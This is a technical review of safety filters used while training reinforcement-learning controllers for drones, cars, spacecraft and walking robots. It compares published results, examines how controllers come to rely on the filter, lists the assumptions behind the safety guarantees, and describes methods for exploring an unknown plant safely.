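The car results from Zhou and colleagues are weaker evidence than the drone results. They do not state how many random seeds they used, and they tested the planner trained with the filter with its filter on, but tested the other planner without one. The filter predicts the car's position relative to the path, so it could reduce tracking errors even if the network had learned nothing extra. Testing the other planner with the filter added would have separated the filter's direct effect from its effect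 on training.

The filter also did not keep training safe. In early episodes it heavily changed the network's proposed actions, yet the car still strayed more than 5 metres from the path, which ended the episode. The filter's optimisation problem has no safe terminal set, so a plan that is safe for 10 steps may leave the car with no safe way to continue. The filter also assumes that speed, slip angle and rotation stay constant over those steps, which is least accurate when the drift is failing.

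On three new tracks, the filtered planner's errors were 26 to 30 percent smaller than a conventional planner's, compared with 64 percent smaller on the training track. Zhou and colleagues did not test the unfiltered network on the new tracks, so these results do not show whether filtered training helps a controller generalise.

### Controllers that choose when to act next

Most controllers act at fixed intervals. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues trained networks to choose both an action and how long to hold it, so that the system needs fewer measurements and messages. The system receives no new commands during the interval, so a long interval is risky when the system is close to falling over. The filter predicts the state at the end of the proposed interval. If the predicted angle is too large, the filter applies a standard linear controller and uses the minimum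 interval.

The reward is higher for longer intervals between updates, and each intervention subtracts 100 points. With DQN and three seeds per task, the best networks held their actions for most of the maximum interval. A standard controller with the same average update rate but fixed intervals lost control within about two seconds on every task. The networks succeeded because they acted quickly when the system was unstable and waited longer when it was calm.

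As the previous section noted, the researchers removed the filter and the penalty together. They also trained a version that kept a penalty for the same predicted violations but had no filter to prevent them. Its algorithm raised the penalty whenever violations exceeded a 1 percent budget. Together, the two tests show more than either does alone:

| Task | Average interval with filter and penalty (seconds) | With adjustable penalty only | With neither |
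|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.304 | 0.266 |
| Cart-pole | 0.308 | 0.149 | 0.167 |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.222 |

The penalty alone helped on the pendulum but gave shorter intervals than no penalty on the other two tasks. This suggests the filter contributed most of the benefit. Haroon and colleagues argue that a learner with a filter can try long intervals safely, whereas one with only a penalty has to choose cautious, short ones. On the quadrotor, the controllers with only a penalty still broke the angle limit on 35 percent of steps.

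These figures come from the best version of each network saved during training. By the end of training, the average interval with the filter fell to 0.150 seconds on the cart-pole and 0.151 on the quadrotor, and the filter intervened on about 12 percent of steps. The version with only a penalty ended at 0.121 and 0.132 seconds. The filter therefore helped the networks find good behaviour but did not reliably prevent them from losing it later in training.

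The benefit also disappeared on a harder task, a drone with 12 state variables, for which the researchers used SAC and a single seed. With neither the filter nor the penalty, the average interval was 0.310 seconds, slightly longer than the 0.302 seconds with both. The filter's remaining advantage was steadier flight, as removing it roughly doubled the drone's tilt. The version with only a penalty reached 0.311 seconds with no violations. Haroon and colleagues suggest that SAC's randomness keeps the policy away from the limits. They changed both the task and the algorithm, so either could explain the different result.

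PPO failed on the pendulum with the filter on. Depending on the reward weights, it either chose the shortest interval or kept triggering the filter, and its best average interval was about 0.09 seconds. The researchers think PPO learns poorly from rare, large penalties because it discards old experience. Hamilton and colleagues' recommendation to combine PPO with a filter may therefore depend on the penalties being small and frequent.

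### Walking robots and other results from 2026

The hardest tasks so far involve legged robots. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues trained four-legged robots to play a game in which one tries to get past the other to a touchdown line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the players behind that filter with a multi-player form of PPO.

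They also extended the theorem of Oh and colleagues to games. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. With perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game restricted to safe strategies. As in the proof for a single learner, the filter passes every safe action, so any safe change of strategy that improved a player's result in the original game would also improve it in the filtered game.

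In simulation, the filtered players won more often than players trained with eight other safe learning methods, with 3,900 matches for each pair of methods. A fall counts as a loss, so the win rate reflects both tactics and safety failures. In tests against a human opponent, the robot used feints to get past and score, and it kept up with sudden changes of direction.

Zhang and colleagues applied filtered training to simulated humanoids. The filter and its backup policy train alongside the task policy and learn from stored samples. Keeping old failures among these samples matters because the task policy produces fewer new ones as it improves behind the filter, and the filter could otherwise lose its ability to recognize failures.

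*SAFTER* (2026) uses a robot navigating around obstacles to examine which part of a filter makes learning faster. It attributes most of the gain to checking whether a backup controller could still recover, and less to the method for computing the correction. The researchers measured speed by when a learner's recent success rate first reached 90 percent, even if it later fell, so the result concerns early learning rather than lasting performance. They also tested navigation on real hardware, with 30 trials per map.

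### Why the results differ

The studies with the clearest comparisons differ in the baseline they used and in whether it had a filter during testing:

| Task | Algorithm and seeds | Unfiltered baseline in tests | Early learning with filter | Final result with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone figure-eight | PPO, 5 | Filter on | Faster | Return 7% higher, or 2% higher than with a penalty |
| Spacecraft inspection | PPO, 10 | Filter off | Much faster | Same inspection, 46% more fuel |
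| Drifting car | DDPG, not stated | Filter off | Faster | Smaller tracking errors |
| Choosing when to act, three small tasks | DQN, 3 | Filter off | Not compared | Longer intervals |
| Choosing when to act, 12-state drone | SAC, 1 | Filter off | Not compared | Similar intervals, less tilt |

Only the figure-eight study tests controllers trained with and without a filter behind the same filter, so it gives the best estimate of what training with a filter adds. It found a 2 percent gain over a penalised baseline, which suggests that some of the larger effects in other studies come from weak baselines or from having the filter active during testing.

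A filter seems to speed up learning most when an unfiltered learner fails early and often. In the inspection task, failures cut episodes short and left the learner with little useful experience. Oh and colleagues saw the same pattern with their simulated car, which gained more from the filter on the Circle task than on the Goal task. Bejarano and colleagues report that the filter's advantage in learning speed also grew as their tasks became more complex and harder to keep safe. If so, the number of state variables matters less than how often the unfiltered learner fails, which would fit the 12-state drone results if SAC already avoids the limits without a filter.

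It also matters whether the rules help with the task. Enforcing the camera and battery rules guided the learner by keeping the inspecting spacecraft in useful positions. The speed limit gave no such guidance and probably accounts for some of the extra time and fuel.

Whether faster learning saves time depends on the simulator. The predictive filter made each step five times slower in the simple drone simulator but only 14 percent slower in the one that ran the drone's internal software. Training the drifting car with a filter took 15 percent longer in total, although Zhou and colleagues note that it reached comparable performance in fewer episodes and could have stopped earlier.

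## Should the trained controller be able to work without the filter?

Researchers disagree about how to test a trained controller. Hamilton and colleagues ranked their training methods by how well the controllers performed with the filter off. *Safety Filtering While Training* kept the filter on in every test and accepts that a controller may depend on it, as long as the filter stays on in operation. Such dependence is a fault only if performance with the filter off matters.

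### Reasons to test without the filter

The filter may stop working. If this happens in 1 run out of 1,000, a controller that always crashes without the filter will crash once per 1,000 runs for this reason, while one that crashes in 1 percent of its unfiltered runs will crash once per 100,000. The second figure assumes that filter failures are unrelated to the controller's mistakes, but a broken position sensor could cause both at once.

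The filter may also need more computing power than the machine has. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, point out that some safety mechanisms need resources that are available only during training, such as the computation for heavy online planning. Training runs with one of their filters took 24 hours each on 64-core servers.

A third reason is that a filter can hide a poor controller. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) trained one car in a line of five to save fuel without getting too close to the others. With DDPG, the car never learned to drive well, but the filter still prevented every violation. They rightly count this as a benefit of the filter, but it also means that a clean safety record is little evidence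 of what the network has learned.

### Reasons to treat the controller and filter as one system

If the filter will always be on, testing the controller without it measures a system that nobody will use. Oh and colleagues prove optimality only for the policy and filter together, and they recommend using the same filter in training and operation. *Turning Safety into Competence* does this with its robots, so that each policy can learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

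A controller and a filter that each work well can also fail when combined. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, warn that adding a filter to a stable controller can produce endless cycles, unbounded trajectories or unwanted resting points. For example, suppose a robot heads straight for a goal directly behind a round obstacle. The filter removes any motion towards the obstacle, which here is all of the robot's motion, so the robot stops permanently. Testing the controller alone would not reveal this. Chen and colleagues therefore optimise the controller and filter together, and in their obstacle-avoidance experiments this could remove such resting points. Their method covers linear systems with linear controllers, so it does not directly apply to neural networks.

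Testing only with the filter on makes sense if the same filter runs in training and operation, the machine can supply the computing power and measurements the filter needs, and engineers have another plan for when the filter fails. If any of these conditions isn't met, the controller also has to work without the filter. Researchers who compare training methods also need to test without the filter, because a filter that keeps every controller from failing hides the differences between them.

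### Why a learner comes to rely on the filter

Suppose a car starts at rest 10 metres from a wall and can accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared. Its reward is higher the sooner it stops at the wall. The fastest way is to accelerate for 5 metres and then brake for 5 metres, which takes about 6.3 seconds.

A network could learn to make this switch itself, but behind a simplex filter that acts continuously, it earns the same return by always proposing full acceleration, because the filter brakes at the last safe moment. Training therefore doesn't favour braking, and constant acceleration is easier to learn. Without the filter, a network that always accelerates hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second. Alshiekh and colleagues write that a learner that receives no punishment for blocked actions "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions".

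The learner also never experiences the consequences of unsafe actions, because the filter blocks them. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), policies trained behind a filter without feedback on blocked actions failed to learn the safety rules. When the filter was removed, they performed worse and broke more rules than policies trained without one.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) shows that controllers can collide without the filter because their training data lacks certain actions or states. In a simulated task with three agents and four obstacles, SAC controllers collided in 98.3 percent of episodes once the filter was removed. Controllers trained with implicit Q-learning, which avoids estimating the value of actions absent from its data, collided in only 8.0 percent. But when the same controllers were tested with 16 agents, both kinds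 collided in every episode. The training data contained no crowded near-collisions, so neither algorithm could learn how to handle them.

### Ending the episode at an intervention

Wagener and colleagues' method, SAILR, removes the free brake by making interventions costly. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated probability of eventual failure if the system takes action a in state s and then follows the backup controller. (Later failures count for less, through the discount factor γ.) The filter blocks the action if

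Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η,

where Q(s, μ) is the same estimate for the backup controller's own action and η is a threshold. The filter therefore blocks actions that are noticeably more dangerous than the backup's. In a state where the backup is useless, few actions are much worse, so the filter lets the learner look for a way out.

The learner's episode ends when the filter intervenes, and the backup controller then steers the system to safety. The last sample in the episode contains the blocked action and a penalty. The car that always accelerates now has its episode end halfway to the wall, so it has to learn to brake. The method also suits PPO, because every recorded action comes from the policy itself.

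The guarantee for the controller alone starts from a simple observation. Until the first intervention, a run with the filter and a run without it are identical. Therefore,

P(failure without filter) ≤ P(failure with filter) + P(at least one intervention).

Training reduces the last term. If the filter always leaves at least one action unblocked, the best policy in the modified problem never triggers it. A policy whose return is within ε of the best can then trigger it with a probability of at most ε/R, where R is the size of the penalty. With R = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the full bound is

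P(failure without filter) ≤ Q(start, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε.

Q(start, μ) is the estimated risk under the backup controller from the starting states, and σ allows for errors that make Q too optimistic.

This bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, it multiplies σ and η by 100, so a threshold of 0.001 adds 10 percentage points to the permitted failure probability. Wagener and colleagues used a threshold of 0.2 in one experiment, which adds 20 to the bound and makes it uninformative, since a probability cannot exceed 1. Keeping the ε term to 5 percentage points requires a policy whose return is within 0.05 of the best, when returns can reach 100 at this discount factor, and PPO does not guarantee this. A larger penalty tightens the safety bound but allows a larger loss of return if the best controller would sometimes trigger the filter.

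The condition that some action always stays unblocked matters in practice, because a filter that checks only the next state can let the controller enter a state where every action is blocked. Suppose entering such a state gives a reward of 1 and staying away gives 0. With a penalty of 1 on the next step and γ = 0.99, entering is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so training favours it. Without the filter, the controller then goes on to fail.

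### Safe in training, unsafe alone

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR with PPO on two simulated robots. A point robot earned reward for moving fast along a circle but had to stay in a region narrower than the circle. The other robot, HalfCheetah, earned reward for running fast but had to keep one part of its body within a height range.

On the point robot, all three versions of SAILR did better than CPO and two other constrained methods, both during training and when the controllers ran alone. On HalfCheetah, SAILR had far fewer violations during training than these methods, and its controllers performed about as well as CPO's.

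A controller can finish training with no violations and still be unsafe without its filter. This happened with one of the two HalfCheetah filters, which predicted only the next height and ended the episode if that height was outside a slightly reduced range. Controllers trained with it were consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think this filter probably created states where it blocked every action. The other filter planned 16 steps ahead, and its controllers stayed safe without it.

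Larger penalties made the HalfCheetah controllers safer without the filter but lowered their returns. None of the methods in the main comparison used the same filter without the penalty and early ending, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of these two changes. Phan and colleagues' cart-pole results give some support to the idea that the changes help, since only the networks trained with penalised, episode-ending interventions worked without the filter.

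### Teaching a second network to make the corrections

Cheng and colleagues use no intervention penalty. They add a second network that learns to reproduce the filter's past corrections, so that

executed action = policy output + second network's output + filter's correction.

Suppose the policy outputs 0.9 and the largest safe action is 0.4, so the filter's correction is −0.5. In this round of training, the second network learns to output about −0.5 in that state, so the next proposal is already close to 0.4 and needs little correction.

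This also reduces action aliasing. About half of the proposals centred on 0.4 are safe, so the learner can more easily find out whether a lower action would be better.

In the exact version of the method, the controller would add up the corrections made to every earlier policy. This would require storing all those policies and solving an optimisation problem for each, so Cheng and colleagues train one network to approximate the sum.

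Cheng and colleagues' safety guarantee covers only the controller with the filter on. The filter solves a quadratic program and uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the error in the known dynamics and the uncertainty of that estimate. If the program always has a solution that satisfies the safety condition, the system stays in the safe set with a chosen probability. They also prove a limit on how far the return of the *proposed* actions can fall after a TRPO update. The proof requires the exact sum of the filter's corrections, and the limit does not apply to safety violations.

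In the pendulum task, the filter's model overstated both the mass and the length by 40 percent, but the pendulum never left the safe region during training. In a representative trial with the first policy, the filter held the pendulum near the edge of that region, but with the last policy it did not intervene.

This suggests that the two networks had learned to balance the pendulum without the filter, but Cheng and colleagues describe no tests with the filter removed. The second network may not have been necessary, since Hamilton and colleagues' PPO controllers learned to work without a filter or a second network in a similar pendulum task.

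Copying the corrections is harder when the best behaviour follows the boundary. For the car that always accelerates, the second network has to output 0 until the halfway point and −2 after it. If the network starts braking a tenth of a second late, the car hits the wall at about 1.1 metres per second. The filter corrects this error while it is on, so the problem would be visible only in the interventions.

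### Recent methods for removing the filter

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* trains policies to imitate a filtered reference controller, alongside the usual training for reward. Without the filter, none of these policies collided in the three-agent setting. With 16 agents, they collided in 2 to 13 percent of episodes, while policies trained without imitation collided in every episode.

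Imitation alone cannot improve on the reference controller. Giving more weight to the reward raised the share of agents that reached their goals from 93.2 to as much as 97.9 percent. It also led to more collisions when there were 16 agents, so a setting that looks best in the training task may be less safe in a harder one.

*CBF-RL* (Ames, 2025) filters actions during training and adds a reward term based on the barrier condition. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. The paper's proof is about how to apply the filter during training, so only the experiments support removing it afterwards.

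### What a test report should contain

A careful tester would ask for three measurements, each with the filter on and off:

| Measurement | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | How well the complete system performs | How well the controller performs alone |
| Violations | Whether the filter prevents them | What could happen if the filter failed |
| Interventions | How much the controller relies on correction | How often the filter would have intervened |

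For the last entry, the filter runs as a monitor that records its decisions without changing any actions. The most useful figure is the time of the first intervention it would have made, because after that point the unfiltered system may enter states that the filtered system never reaches.

Both sets of tests should use the same starting states and give results for each training seed. The tester should also run a controller trained without a filter through both sets, to check whether filtered training caused any drop in performance.

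Switching off the filter on real hardware may be too dangerous, but filtered runs still give an upper limit on the risk of running without it, by Wagener and colleagues' inequality. If 1,000 filtered flights have no violations and the filter intervenes in 8 of them, the controller alone would be expected to fail in at most about 0.8 percent of flights under the same conditions, apart from sampling error. The tester has to count the flights with at least one intervention, because the average number of interventions per flight does not give this limit. If a cautious filter intervenes on every flight, the limit is 100 percent, and the tester has to go back to the simulator to test the controller alone.

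## What does the safety guarantee cover, and is it worth having in a simulator?

The safety guarantee of a runtime assurance filter is a conditional statement. The system stays in the safe set at every step, whatever the network proposes, *if*

- the system starts in the safe set;
- the written constraints cover everything that could go wrong;
- the filter receives the true state;
- the filter's model predicts the plant's motion, apart from disturbances of a known maximum size;
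- the filter checks often enough for the speed at which the plant changes;
- some available action always meets all the constraints, and the filter finds it.

If any condition fails, the proof no longer applies, although the filter may still prevent many accidents. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to engineers' confidence in a system, but that engineers should still have some confidence in the primary controller.

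### Starting states and written rules

Suppose a car is 6 metres from a wall, moving towards it at 4 metres per second, and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 8 metres to stop, so it starts outside the safe set. A filter that brakes at once reduces the speed of impact to 2 metres per second but cannot prevent the crash.

A filter also enforces only the rules that engineers write. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, the temperature rule covers one side of the spacecraft, so another side could overheat without breaking any rule. The rule about failed thrusters covers only the next 500 seconds, so a spacecraft that would drift into its target after 600 seconds still complies.

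In engineering, verification means checking whether a system meets its requirements, and validation means checking whether it meets its users' needs. A proof that the filter enforces its rules is verification, so it cannot show that the rules are the right ones.

### Errors in the state and the model

Suppose the car's sensors report a speed of 4 metres per second when the true speed is 4.2. The filter calculates a stopping distance of 8 metres, but the car needs 8.82. If the distance reading can also be wrong by 0.1 metres, the filter must keep a reserve of 0.92 metres to be safe at this speed. A delay of a tenth of a second in the distance reading would add another 0.4 metres.

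Errors in the model have similar effects. Suppose the filter's model assumes the car can brake at 1 metre per second squared, but the car manages only 0.8. At 4 metres per second, the filter calculates a stopping distance of 8 metres, when the car needs 10. At 9 metres from the wall, the filter therefore calculates a margin of 1 metre and does not brake yet. Even if it braked fully from that moment, the car would hit the wall at about 1.3 metres per second. Checking again at the next step would not help, because the car would already be braking as hard as it can.

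If engineers know that the brakes always deliver at least 0.8, they can design the filter for that value. The guarantee then covers every car with brakes at least that strong, but the highest speed the filter permits 10 metres from the wall falls from about 4.5 to 4 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general version of this method, in which the model includes a range of possible motions and the safe set must work for all of them.

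Filters that simulate a backup controller are more affected by model error the further ahead they simulate. In the braking example, the predicted position is wrong by 0.1 metres after one second and by 1.6 metres after four.

Even a tiny error also takes the system out of some backup sets. For example, a spacecraft can circle another without fuel only if its speed exactly matches its position. According to the equations of motion in the inspection study, a speed error of 1 millimetre per second along the orbit shifts the spacecraft by about 18 metres in one revolution around the Earth. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a backup controller that steers the system back towards such a set.

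A model can also leave out something important. Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues assume that the Earth never blocks the sunlight. With their orbital rate and the Sun in the plane of the orbit, as in their simulator, a real spacecraft would spend about 35 minutes of every 102-minute orbit in shadow. The battery's starting charge lasts less than seven minutes without sunlight, so a spacecraft that entered the shadow with that charge would reach its battery limit whichever way the filter turned it.

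Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) point out in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that a system can remain safe with a wrong model if the model never underestimates the danger. A filter that assumes braking of 0.7 when the car manages 0.8 makes this kind of harmless error.

### Slow checks and conflicting rules

An ASIF, the type of filter that makes the smallest correction, checks how fast the safety margin is shrinking at one instant. In the earlier braking example, an ASIF with α = 1 allows full acceleration at 4 metres per second if the wall is at least 16 metres away. If the filter checks only once per second, a car that starts 16 metres away accelerates for the whole second and ends up 11.5 metres from the wall, moving at 5 metres per second. It needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it crashes even though its acceleration passed the check. Checking ten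 times per second would have prevented this, as would checking the state predicted for the end of the second.

Rules can also conflict, even when the system could obey either one alone forever. Suppose the car must not hit the wall and must also keep moving at 1 metre per second or more because a truck is following it. It can obey the first rule by stopping and the second by driving on, but it can't obey both for long. At 1 metre per second, an ASIF with α = 1 has no permitted action once the wall is less than 1.5 metres away.

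Testing the starting state against each rule separately would not reveal this conflict. Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues draw a random orientation for the spacecraft at the start of each episode and redraw it until it violates no rule. This ensures the spacecraft satisfies every rule at that moment, but not that a single sequence of actions can keep satisfying them all.

Their filter can relax most rules when they conflict, with a penalty that depends on a weight. The paper recommends a weight of zero for rules that the spacecraft must never break, but in the printed formula a weight of zero removes the penalty for breaking them. To make a rule unbreakable, an engineer has to remove the option of relaxing it, as the researchers did for collisions. The optimization problem may then have no solution, so the engineer also needs to decide what the filter does in that case.

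### What changes in a simulator

A simulator makes several of these conditions much easier to meet:

| Condition | In a simulator | On a physical machine |
|---|---|---|
| Safe start | The program can redraw the state until it is safe | Operators must bring the machine into a safe state |
| Correct constraints | Engineers must write them | Engineers must write them, and more can go wrong |
| True state | The filter can read it from memory | Sensors measure it with errors and delays |
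| Accurate model | The filter can use the simulator's own equations | Engineers must find a limit on the model's error |
| Frequent checks | The filter can check every simulated step | The plant keeps moving between checks |
| A solution | The simulator can wait for the solver | The solver must finish in time |

If the filter uses the simulator's equations, its predictions can match the simulated plant exactly. If they do, and the filter's rules are correct and it finds a solution at every step, the guarantee holds exactly, but only for the simulated plant.

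A million simulated steps without a violation would therefore provide little evidence that the filter keeps the car with weak brakes safe. If both the filter and the simulator assume braking of 1 metre per second squared, the test never exposes the filter to a value of 0.8. To transfer the guarantee to a real machine, engineers need a limit on how much the machine differs from the model.

Suppose each predicted state is at most a distance ε from the true one, and the safety margin h changes by at most K times the distance between two states. The filter can then require

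h(predicted state) ≥ Kε

in place of h ≥ 0. The true margin cannot be negative if the predicted margin is at least Kε. The backup controller must be able to meet this stricter requirement from every state in the safe set, which usually makes the set smaller.

The limit has to cover the machine's worst errors, unlike the one in the earlier drone study.

Engineers can make simulated tests more informative by giving the filter and the plant different models, as Cheng and colleagues did with their pendulum. Such a test shows which modeling errors the filter can tolerate, but engineers still have to show that the filter's modeling errors on the real machine fall within that range.

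Correcting the filter for the real machine also changes the environment in which the network operates. At 4 metres per second, a filter that assumes braking of 0.8 metres per second squared intervenes 10 metres from the wall instead of 8. A network that learned to rely on the later intervention will trigger the corrected filter more often, so its performance in simulation may not carry over even if the new filter is safe.

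Testing alone is a poor substitute for a guarantee when the required failure rate is very low. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, one in a billion flight hours. One aircraft flying nonstop would take about 114,000 years to fly that long. Simulated flights can accumulate hours much faster, but they are evidence about the aircraft only to the extent that the simulator matches it.

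### Does a simulated learner need protection?

A crash in a simulator harms nobody. Yang and colleagues write that engineers with an accurate simulator can train the controller there and then install it, without safe exploration. Safe exploration is needed when the controller learns on the real system, either from scratch or to improve a policy trained in simulation. They add that learning on the real system is common because robots and self-driving cars rarely have perfect simulators.

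The objection is right about physical harm, so the case for using a filter in simulation has to rest on other benefits.

One reason to use the filter in a simulator is that the network trains under the conditions in which it will operate. This does not apply if the controller will operate without the filter. In the earlier figure-eight study, the gain over a penalised baseline was small, and an engineer might get much of the benefit by switching the filter on only for the last part of training.

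A filter may also reduce the number of wasted samples. If the simulation continues after a car has hit a wall, the learner collects experience that is useless for the task. Ending the episode at the crash also removes those samples, without a filter. The filter's remaining advantage is that it lets an unskilled learner reach later parts of the task, as it did in the spacecraft inspection study.

Engineers can also use simulation to rehearse learning on hardware, so that they find conflicting rules, slow solvers and badly chosen penalties before these can cause damage. The rehearsal is most useful if the simulator includes the real machine's sensor errors, delays and model errors, because these cause the problems that are hardest to solve later.

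The filter also has drawbacks. In the figure-eight simulations, the computing time it added outweighed the savings in samples. It also prevents the controller from experiencing unsafe actions, which it could try without risk in a simulator.

Ending the episode at a violation takes much less work, but its effect depends on the reward. If every safe step earns 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99, the learner can lose up to 100 points of future reward by crashing. If the learner instead loses 1 point per step until the car reaches its goal, it can score higher by crashing. Ignoring discounting, it loses 10 points if it crashes after 10 steps and 100 points if it completes a safe trip of 100 steps. The designer has to add a crash penalty of more than 90 points to make the safe trip score higher.

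Penalties for violations are also easy to add, and they improved controllers more than filters did in Hamilton and colleagues' docking experiments. They are therefore a sensible first choice when training happens only in simulation and the controller will later run without a filter. A filter is easier to justify if it will stay on in operation, if the unfiltered learner fails too early to see most of the task, or if learning will continue on hardware.

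### Exploring an unknown plant

The filters described so far need a model of the plant before training starts. Without one, the learner has to build one from data, but it can gather data safely only where the model is already good enough.

Suppose engineers don't know how strongly a car brakes at each setting of the brake command. In a test, a command of 0.5 gives a deceleration of 0.4 metres per second squared. They know that the deceleration changes by at most 1 for each unit change in the command, so a command of 0.8 must give a deceleration between 0.1 and 0.7. To be safe, the filter uses the lowest value, 0.1, and therefore allows 80 metres for the car to stop from 4 metres per second with this command.

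A second test, at 0.7, gives 0.56. This narrows the range for a command of 0.8 to between 0.46 and 0.66, which reduces the required distance to about 17 metres. The safe region is now larger, so the car can collect data in states that were previously off limits.

Yang and colleagues turn this process into an algorithm called safe equilibrium exploration (SEE). Its model gives a set of possible next states for each state and action, and this set must contain the true next state. A feasible zone is a collection of state-action pairs in which every state obeys the constraints. For each pair, every possible next state must also belong to the zone, paired with at least one action. The algorithm repeats two steps:

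1. It finds the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. It collects data throughout this zone and removes from the model every transition that the data rule out.

For the first step, it calculates a danger value G(s, a) that is 0 if the system can stay safe forever and γᴺ if the worst case leads to a violation after N steps. This value satisfies

G(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) γ max over possible s′ of [min over a′ of G(s′, a′)],

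where c(s) is 1 if state s breaks a constraint and 0 otherwise. The maximum assumes the worst next state that the model allows, and the minimum assumes the best response to it. The pairs with G = 0 form the largest feasible zone.

The second step needs an assumption that links tested and untested actions, like the limit on how quickly braking changes with the command. Yang and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant L, which means that two state-action pairs a distance d apart lead to next states at most Ld apart. They prove that the zone cannot grow without new information about pairs outside it. The learner collects data only inside the zone, so that information has to come from an assumption of this kind.

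They also prove that the model never becomes less certain and the zone never shrinks. The process ends at an equilibrium, where data from the zone can no longer improve the model and the zone can't be expanded using that model. With finitely many states and actions, this takes a finite number of rounds. The final zone may still be smaller than it would be with a perfect model.

These results require that the plant has no random disturbances, the starting model contains the plant's true dynamics, the starting zone is not empty, and L is not too low. They also require that the learner can start from any state, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible on hardware.

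The tests used three simulated systems with finite grids of states: a mass moving along a line (the double integrator), a pendulum, and a unicycle that has to avoid an obstacle. The last column shows the share of the largest zone under the true model that the method found.

| System | Assumed L | Rounds | Share of true zone found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
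| Double integrator | 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
| Pendulum | 3.00 | 14 | 52.1% |
| Pendulum | 4.00 | 1 | 8.6% |
| Unicycle | 3.00 | 10 | 95.8% |

The true constant for the double integrator is 1.73. Overestimating it by 10 percent only slowed the method, but a 16 percent overestimate stopped exploration almost immediately. Underestimating it could remove correct transitions from the model and make the zone unsafe. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it gradually, and they describe a way to estimate the constant from data. But the data come from inside the zone, and the plant may change more abruptly outside it.

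The method had no violations in these tests. However, the researchers had built each starting model around the true next states, so it was certain to contain them. The tests therefore support the algorithm under its assumptions but don't show how easily engineers could satisfy those assumptions on a real machine. The researchers also measured the size of the zone but not the performance of a controller trained inside it.

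The method also scales poorly. Finding every transition that the data rule out is computationally intractable in general, so the method uses an approximation that misses some. This may be one reason it found only half of the pendulum's zone. Even the approximation's worst-case computing time grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. Halving the grid spacing for two state variables multiplies the number of pairs by about 4 and the time by about 64, and the larger sets of possible next states add to that time.

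### Learning the filter and controller together

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks to apply a similar idea to larger systems. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, learns a filter, a controller and a model of the plant. "Dyna-style" refers to an older approach in which a learner practises on experience generated by a model it has learned.

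The model consists of seven networks that each predict the next state. They tend to agree where they have enough data and to disagree elsewhere, so the method uses their disagreement to estimate where the model is reliable. Each round has three stages:

1. The seven networks train on all the plant data collected so far.
2. A new filter trains entirely inside the learned model. It earns 1 point for every step that is both safe and within the reliable region, and loses 100 points if the system leaves either.
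3. A new controller trains behind the filter, using both the learned model and 40,000 steps on the plant. The new plant data then enlarge the reliable region for the next round.

The filter network's output sets the direction and strictness of a boundary between permitted and blocked actions. The filter then executes the permitted action closest to the proposed one. On a cart that accepts forces from −1 to 1, an output of 0.1 permits all forces of at least −0.8, while an output of 0.75 permits only those of at least 0.5. Training also penalises strict boundaries to discourage unnecessary blocking.

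When the filter overrides an action, the controller learns from the action it proposed, with a penalty equal to the size of the correction. The plant model learns from the executed action, because that action produced the next state.

Eisele and colleagues define safety over a finite period and with high probability, because they allow for unlimited random disturbances. With their discount factor of 0.99, the filter considers about 100 steps on average. They also prove a lower limit on the expected time to failure:

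E[T] ≥ log_γ((1 − Q(1 − γ))/2),

where Q is the filter's expected return. If Q is 90, for example, the expected time is at least 298 steps. That is an average, so some runs could fail much sooner. The formula also requires the true value of Q, while the algorithm has only a learned estimate, and it applies to the real plant only as far as the learned model is accurate.

They tested this accuracy on CartPole, a simulated cart that must balance a pole while moving to a goal near the end of its track. In the two slices of the state space they examined, every prediction within the reliable region was less than 0.01 from the true next state. This is good evidence for the method of estimating reliability, but it covers only one-step predictions from a single training run.

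CartPole has four state variables. The other test task, Walker, is a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six motor commands, far more than SEE could handle on a grid. Eisele and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds:

- On CartPole, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per training run and a higher return than the two other safe learning methods.
- On Walker, its return was similar to that of PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that limits the expected number of failures.
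- On both tasks, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than any method in the comparison.

A similar model-based learner without a safety mechanism earned higher returns on both tasks, so the reduction in failures came with some loss of performance. On Walker, Dyna-SAuR's return also stopped improving early, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of enlarging the reliable region when there are many state variables.

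The failure counts leave out the data the method needs to build its first filter. Eisele and colleagues collected 30,000 steps for CartPole and 4 million for Walker, without safety constraints. They also left an equally long initial period out of the other methods' counts, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But on a physical robot that acts 100 times per second, 4 million steps would be about 11 hours of operation without the filter. Engineers could use existing records instead, if they include a wide enough variety of actions. For the tests, the researchers used controllers that could already balance the cart or robot, and replaced every second action with a random one.

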